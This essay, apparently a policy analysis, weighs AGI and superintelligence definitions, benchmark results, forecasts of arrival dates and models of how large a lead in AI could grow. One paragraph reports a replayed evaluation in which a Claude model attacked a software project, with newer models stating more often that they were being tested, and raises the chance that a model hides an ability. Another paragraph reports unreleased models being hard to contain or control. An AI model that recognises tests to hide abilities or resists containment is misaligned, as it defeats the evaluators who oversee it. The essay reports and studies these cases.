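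Cognition's results rank models against one another and include no score for human programmers. People might not get full marks either, since in 80% of the tasks the reference answer differs from the change the project adopted. The scores therefore can't establish that people are better than Claude at this work. But they are evidence against the claim that Claude is vastly better than people at nearly everything, because such a system should easily meet a standard that a couple of dozen people wrote for their own projects. The skill Claude lacks, working out what someone wants from incomplete instructions, matters in most jobs.

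AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, shows a different weakness. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with this rate that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would get about 24 wrong and decline to answer the other 16. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so frequent guessing is a fault of particular models and not of AI in general.

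Gemini 4 Argon's other results are mixed, so the answer to which company has the most capable model depends on which test one trusts. Gemini 4 Argon guesses much less than GPT-6 Astra's successor, and it beat GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCS 2 by 26 tasks to 22. But it scored only 26.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, far behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Attempts to score generality

Researchers call this pattern "jagged" capability. Post-training probably explains much of it, since it works best where software can check the answers. It works better for mathematical proofs, which the proof checker Lean can verify, than for planning a wedding, because no program can check whether the guests enjoyed it.

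Any single threshold is hard to apply to AI systems because a system that is strong in one ability may be weak in another, so whether it passes depends on how the tester combines the scores. One number can summarise human mental ability tolerably well because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to combine them. Two of its authors, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, also helped write the paper that proposed MAIM. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and measures it with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10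 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
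| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total score is a little over halfway to AGI, but if AGI requires the full adult level in every ability, GPT-5 had met that requirement in only two of ten. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero, because it scored zero for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also challenges the simple average. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, though such a system could still score 90 under equal weights.

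Reynolds describes the usual remedies, very long inputs and searchable external records, as ways to "fake persistence". This may be too harsh for strategic purposes, since a defence ministry would hardly care whether a system stored last week's work in its weights or in its notes, as long as it could retrieve it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, identifies a strength of the psychological approach: the ten abilities come from an existing theory, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones its model lacks. The paper also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A state that wanted an autonomous researcher would need to know whether a system that met the definition could also work unprompted.

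The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, so they leave out every model behind the proofs of late 2026. Testing newer models could show that AGI had arrived but couldn't detect superintelligence, because the scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so the system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't score any higher in that subject.

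Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached a very different verdict in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The comment starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Chen and colleagues cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans (extract reposted by Conffab, 2026).

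That is strong evidence that a model can converse like a person, but weak evidence about anything a conversation doesn't require, such as learning a job over several months. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. The difference matters because "general intelligence" might only require competence across many kinds of task, while Hendrycks and colleagues require a well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities. A model with a bad memory can meet the first standard but not the second. The two papers disagree much more about the standard than about what the models can do.

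### What public tests miss

Tests become less useful as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February that this once-popular coding test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. An outdated test also hides differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 10 points on FrontierCode 1.1, the previous version of that test (54.6% to 44.2%), but by 28 points on the current version, FrontierCode 2.0 (45.5% to 17.7%). An analyst using these scores to judge how far China was behind would have got very different impressions depending on the version.

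Models can also recognise a test, which makes the results harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test could in principle also hide an ability. Rendall and colleagues call present assessments of AI capabilities "imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour, and frequently off target", and they worry that rival states will therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

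The largest gap in the public evidence is that the strongest models are unreleased. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, though some insiders think the problem is fixable. Outsiders can't check how much more powerful these models are. But an unreleased model solved the invariant subspace problem, and the public learned of it 18 days later. Alpöge also discussed the timing of the Riemann announcement with Anthropic's leadership. The public record therefore shows only the minimum that current systems can do, and the companies largely decide when to disclose more.

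### Which definitions today's systems meet

The table applies the main definitions to the public evidence.

| Definition | Verdict, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than most people at most cognitive tasks | Probably met | "Most" leaves room for weak spots such as memory |
| Better than the best experts in some fields | Met | The proofs of late 2026 |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Undecided | "Almost all things" leaves much less room for weak spots |
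| Google DeepMind's superintelligence | Not met | Wide range of tasks required; failures on 20 of 48 in FrontierCS 2 |
| OpenAI's superintelligence | Undecided | No stated range of tasks; few tests against experts who have AI help |
| Future of Life Institute, Segal, and the MAIM paper | Not met | Uneven performance across tasks |
| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | Untestable | No stated level of ability |

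The first verdict is only "probably" because none of these tests compares a current model with ordinary people across a wide range of tasks. GPT-5 was already at or near a well-educated adult's level in knowledge, writing and mathematics in 2025, and later models are much stronger, so they probably beat most people at most desk work. Including physical tasks would change the answer, but few of the definitions do.

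It is unclear whether today's systems meet OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans who may use AI themselves. The Riemann proof counts against AI having reached this level in mathematics, since months of Alpöge's guidance apparently added something that Claude lacked. The invariant subspace proof is evidence that it had. A fair test would give the same problems to a model alone and to experts using that model, and compare the results.

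All of these verdicts rest on public evidence, so an unreleased model could in principle overturn the negative ones. The proofs don't suggest that one has, because they show great depth in mathematics, while the definitions that current systems fail require breadth. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their internal models' scores on varied, loosely specified work. Outsiders would learn much more from those scores than from another proof of a famous theorem.

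## Comparing forecasts of when it will arrive

No public system is yet a superintelligence in the usual sense, so any arrival date is a forecast. Published dates for AI that outperforms people at nearly everything range from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they answer different questions. To compare two forecasts, a reader needs to know what each one predicts, how probable the forecaster thinks it is by the stated date, what method produced the figure, when the forecaster made it, and what the forecaster gains if people believe it.

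A forecast of when AGI will arrive is of little use without a definition of AGI. In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 (recorded in the collection *2025 in AI predictions*). Because he predicted only a claim, a press release would be enough to prove him right. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the yearly *State of AI Report*, ended the nine predictions in its October 2026 edition with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that this is the only one of the nine without a definition, which will make it hard to grade in a year's time.

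### Current forecasts

Lee contrasts Benaich's prediction with a forecast that does define what it predicts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel behind it, known as LEAP, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

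The AI Futures Project is at the other extreme. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

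Other people also revised their dates that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also finds many sceptics. In Washington, Segal qualifies the lab leaders' forecast of three to five years, saying that superintelligence "is not a given". The table also includes *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of AI researchers.

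| Forecaster | Made in | What arrives | Date and probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Survey |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Survey |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026 or 2027 | Judgement |
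| LEAP experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 | Survey |
| Segal, Washington | 2026 | AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields | Three to five years, if scaling holds | Reported view of lab leaders |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027, no probability | Judgement |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Models and judgement |
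| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, no probability | Judgement |

The LEAP panel's forecast is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, and their definitions can't explain the gap. Apart from its limit on cost, LEAP's target is easier to meet, because it covers 90% of non-physical tasks instead of virtually all and compares AI with the top tenth of experts instead of the very best. Timing explains part of the gap, because LEAP's members answered before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast in November. Another part comes from Lifland and colleagues' assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. Their 2027 date is therefore an estimate of what is technically feasible, not a prediction that governments and companies will let it happen. The rest of the gap reflects real disagreement, mostly about how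 much AI will speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project classes "top-expert-dominating AI" as AGI, but it would also meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which requires only that a general system beat every human at most tasks. A headline about AGI in 2027 and another about superintelligence in 2027 may therefore be about the same kind of system.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both have a motive to give early dates. Amodei's company needs investors to believe that powerful AI is near, and the AI Futures Project, which campaigns for a delay, needs officials to believe this too. That is a reason to check their figures, but hardly a reason to reject them.

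### One survey with two answers

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A journal published the survey in 2025, so the forecasts are older than the article's date suggests. Most questions went to only some of the respondents. The 50% chance by 2047 comes from 1,714 answers about tasks, and the 50% chance by 2116 comes from 774 answers about occupations.

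Both dates are correct, but quoting only one is misleading. In their introduction, Rendall and colleagues give the 2047 date but not the 2116 one. They also describe machines that outperform people at "nearly all" tasks, although the question was about "every task".

The 69-year gap makes little sense as a belief about the world. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or very nearly. Both questions told respondents to consider what is feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons:

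- Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
- "Occupation" may suggest physical work in a way that "task" doesn't.
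- Some people may have answered about adoption in spite of the instructions.

The results contain another contradiction. Respondents expected AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after the date they gave for AI being able to do every task, which must include those problems. About 250 people answered each question about a specific task, so the three-year gap may be noise, but respondents clearly weren't working from one consistent picture of the future.

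The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance, and the others gave probabilities for fixed years. For the task question, the first method put the 50% point at 2040, 17 years away, and the second put it at 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two methods equal weight. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps depend on the analyst's judgement. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

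The 2047 date is therefore much less precise than it looks. It also isn't a date for superintelligence in the usual sense, because the machines in the question need only be better than human workers, not far better, though they must also be cheaper and do physical work.

### How the surveys moved

Researchers' forecasts of when machines would be able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey in the series, in which 352 responses gave even odds of this happening by 2061. A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060 for "every or almost every task", and the 2022 survey in the original series also gave 2060. The 2023 survey, which followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, moved the date 13 years earlier, to 2047. The original series has given a much later date for all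 occupations from the start, at about 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

Not all later surveys give earlier dates. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for solving an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, slightly later than the 2023 answer. LEAP's 2026 forecast of 2050 is also later than 2047, even though its target excludes physical work. LEAP has different members, so this isn't a trend, but it shows that a broad panel can stay cautious while full-time specialists bring their dates forward by years.

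### The authors of *AI 2027* change their minds

Even when *AI 2027* came out, its authors didn't think an intelligence explosion in 2027 was more likely than not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already slipped to 2028. The other authors' medians were later still. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

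In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised that estimate to 75%. Their own forecasts had also moved later, but in April they moved them earlier again. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

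A simple model in the AI Futures Project's August update shows how such dates arise. It starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The time still to go is then

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

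which means about May 2028. However, Kokotajlo also gave a rough lower bound of 1.04 for the present uplift. With that figure, the same formula gives 44 months, or spring 2030. The forecast thus depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well. The group had two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the authors chose the inputs themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views.

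The November revision relies mainly on a METR report about Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from about 15, a speed-up of 1.9 times. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use, that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news site, covered the revision and the METR report two days after the revision came out.

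Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had a chance of under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. They kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In half of the remaining futures, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

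The method is reasonable if the 1.7 speed-up is right, but it magnifies any error in that number because it keeps only the futures in which AI was already speeding things up dramatically. The number is uncertain, and 凤凰网 reports that METR's speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are. A speed-up of 1.1 would mean almost nothing has changed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version omits the supporting evidence. Several of the extrapolations also use Anthropic's own data, so they would all be wrong if Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed.

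The METR figures are still the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. They justify moving forecast dates earlier, but one company's record over a single year is weak support for a forecast of superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds.

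### Who was too slow

The best reason to take early dates seriously is that most forecasts of recent AI progress were too late. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

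| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
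| Annualised revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue, largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, so Todd's 32% forecast for FrontierMath was high at the time. Todd also expected a score of 97% in 2030, but models came within three points of that more than three years early. Todd gives two explanations for these low forecasts. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts fell between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Second, Todd misjudged how steady progress appears in test scores. When a model improves at a constant rate, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%,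 so a score that has risen slowly for a year may suddenly rise much faster.

Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI's help in November 2026. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

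"Almost everyone" is an exaggeration, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about right on a test of AI research skills and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Company leaders' predictions also look worse when marked more strictly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site selects the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would count it as nearly right.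 Todd's approach is more useful to a government deciding whether it has two years or twenty.

### From test scores to a date

These results should move estimated dates earlier, including LEAP's 2050, since LEAP's members were among those who underestimated progress. How much earlier is unclear, because nobody knows what score corresponds to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project had the same problem with a much lower threshold, the automated coder. It used to forecast the coder's arrival from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but the August update says that no one knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. If forecasters can't identify the task length needed for automated programming, extending the same curve to superintelligence is mostly guesswork.

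AI doesn't master tasks in the order people expect, either. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers thought that solving famous unsolved mathematical problems would take AI the longest, at 27 years. They expected AI to be able to write a high-quality machine learning paper after 19 years and to wire a new house after 17. AI then helped to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics within about three years. That result doesn't show that AI can do the other tasks on the list, such as wiring a house, even though researchers expected those to take less time.

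Test scores carry some information about ability beyond the test. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and producing new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, however, so the gap may be larger in other fields. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters who were furthest off on test scores could therefore be nearly right about the economy, which is closer to what matters for the balance of power.

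The abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November assessment for METR (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Forecasters may therefore have the least reliable data just when a small change in the trend would move the predicted date most.

### Planning for three years or for twenty

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can determine a policy before anyone has debated the policy itself. Suppose one official in Washington expects superintelligence in three years and another expects it in twenty, but they agree about everything else.

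An official who expects superintelligence in three years wants to deny China as many chips as possible now, because the data centres that matter will mostly contain hardware bought in the next year or two. This official is not very worried that export controls might encourage China to build a better chip industry by 2040. That is the main worry for an official who expects superintelligence in twenty years, because China may have enough time to succeed. Selling Chinese companies some chips and keeping them dependent on these imports could then be the better choice.

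The right level of secrecy also depends on the forecast. If superintelligence is three years away, the model weights that a thief could copy next year may be close to the decisive ones. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't yet deserve a security rating that requires protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. An official with the three-year forecast would start by getting the labs to that standard, and would accept a lot of disruption to research. In twenty years, today's weights will be worthless. An official with the twenty-year forecast has to protect the country's ability to keep producing good research, which strict secrecy could damage. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Closing the labs to foreigners might therefore do little harm by 2029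 but a great deal by 2046.

Three years is hardly enough time to negotiate a treaty with inspections, let alone ratify one. An official who expects superintelligence that soon needs arrangements that leaders can agree on quickly, such as a hotline or a mutual pause. An official who expects it later has time to develop ways of verifying an agreement, but also an excuse to leave the work to a successor.

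Forecasters who expect an early date disagree about what to do. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that an industry-wide pause is urgent, followed by an international agreement, partly because they think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also found AGI by 2027 plausible, wanted the United States to win the race. Support for slowing down now extends well beyond a few forecasters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

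Neither official should plan around a single date. The survey that gave 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so even someone who trusts it completely has reason to prepare for an early arrival. If better security for model weights costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if superintelligence arrives within three years, it is worth buying when the probability of such an arrival is above 5%. A crash programme that costs 10 units to prevent the same loss is worth buying only when the probability is above 50%. That is near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for its own, lower threshold, and far above what the researchers' survey supports. The officials could therefore agree on the security without agreeing on dates, but they would need to settle their argument about dates to agree on the crash programme.

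## Estimating how large a lead could grow and how long it would last

A lead of a few months matters only if AI is improving fast. Suppose that capability doubles every T months and that the leader is L months ahead of a follower on the same path. The leader's system is then more capable by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every twelve months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, a gap the follower could often offset with more money or better staff. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

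"Capability" here means a score on an index of what AI systems can do, not military power. The formula doesn't imply that a state with 64 times a rival's score could defeat that rival.

The size of a lead also depends on the index used to measure it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year for the best models, so it has no fixed doubling time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates the problem with chess. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. Chess programs that gain the same number of Elo points every year also multiply their strength by the same factor every year, so their progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. A claim that a leader will be 64 times more capable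 is therefore unclear unless the scale is specified. Measuring the lead in months avoids this problem, because it depends only on when the follower reaches the leader's present score.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The doubling time would shrink if AI systems took over the research that improves them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new hardware, so it is the most likely to leave one company or country far ahead. A loop that depended on factories would be slower and give other industrial powers more time to respond.

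Ord sets out the usual model of such a loop. If A is the capability of AI systems, it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into progress. When r is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each takes less time, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date.

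Economists calculate r from two effects that slow research. First, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some duplicate one another's work. λ, which is at most 1, measures how much of the benefit remains. Second, ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. If A is the efficiency with which a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers, doubling A doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, which gives r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the scarcer ideas.

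In this model each doubling takes a fixed fraction f of the time the last one took, where f = 2^(β − λ). If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

T + fT + f²T + … = T ÷ (1 − f)

Ord retells a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (f = 0.5), so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. If f were 0.9, they would take 20 years, and at 0.95 they would take 40. Nobody can measure λ and β precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and Ord warns that behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences.

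A follower who stayed six months behind on Solomonoff's curve would get little warning before the leader pulled far ahead. If m is the number of months left before the leader's curve becomes vertical, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 6/m. That factor is 1.25 with two years left, 2 with six months left and 7 with one month left.

No real system will improve infinitely often in four years, so the size of the gap depends on what interrupts the process. Ord's main candidate is the "generation time", the time each round of improvement takes. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better way to pre-train models takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades. If there is a minimum generation time, the curve can't become vertical, however much each round adds. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate from its present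 exponential rate to a much faster exponential rate, then level off.

During the fast exponential phase, the formula 2^(L/T) applies again with a smaller T. If the doubling time were one month, a six-month lead would put the leader ahead by a constant factor of 64. Once the leader's progress levelled off, a follower on the same path would catch up six months later, and the factor would fall back to 1. The advantage could last longer if the leader used it to stop the follower, or if the follower levelled off at a lower point. The second case is possible because Ord's possible ceilings include the limits of a particular kind of chip.

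A lead could become dangerous without any of this. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year. If the follower got this speed-up six months after the leader, it would remain six months behind, but that gap would now equal five years of progress at the old rate. A follower that never automated its research would lose another nine months of ordinary progress to the leader every month.

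### Objections and the first evidence

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues list among what might be the strongest sceptical arguments, denies that the growth these models need is likely. One objection is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. This is evidence that β is well above zero, but not that it exceeds λ. AI could also increase the number of researchers far more than 18-fold.

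Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it, citing chess and weather forecasting, where huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains. Ord's remarks about Elo ratings weaken the chess example, because whether the gains look steady depends on the rating scale. His objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting, where accuracy has a natural unit.

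Bottlenecks seem to me the more serious problem for anyone predicting a sudden lead.

If AI does half of the research work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes only twice as fast, and if AI does 90%, it goes at most ten times as fast. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a Google DeepMind paper, notes that even fully automated researchers must run experiments and wait for physical results. AI researchers also compete for the chips that run those experiments.

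Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

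A few weeks later, in an interview on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited, calling recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to claim that the process runs by itself.

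The two statements are compatible. Launching four variants in five weeks is a faster release schedule, but it doesn't necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. AI could also be contributing a great deal without raising the overall rate of progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became scarcer. The October finding deserves more weight because it covers the whole research process, although the company also has an interest in finding no acceleration, since it might otherwise need stricter safeguards.

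The main evidence against an explosive lead is METR's estimate, from its study of Anthropic, that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At that rate, a seven-month lead contains about a year of ordinary progress, which is useful but far from an explosion. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the pace of its index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Rivals can copy a new training method, so that kind of acceleration needn't lengthen anyone's lead.

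*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a disagreement about the automation of AI research. Some observers see the growing use of AI in the leading companies as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

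### How followers catch up

Theft can erase even a large lead overnight, because a follower that copies the leader's weights then has the leader's model. A follower that could do this every six months would never be much more than six months behind. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts therefore think espionage could make any advantage from superintelligence short-lived. But a thief who gets only the weights, not the training method, still has to work out how to build the next model. A model stolen just before the leader automates its research is also worth much less than one stolen just after.

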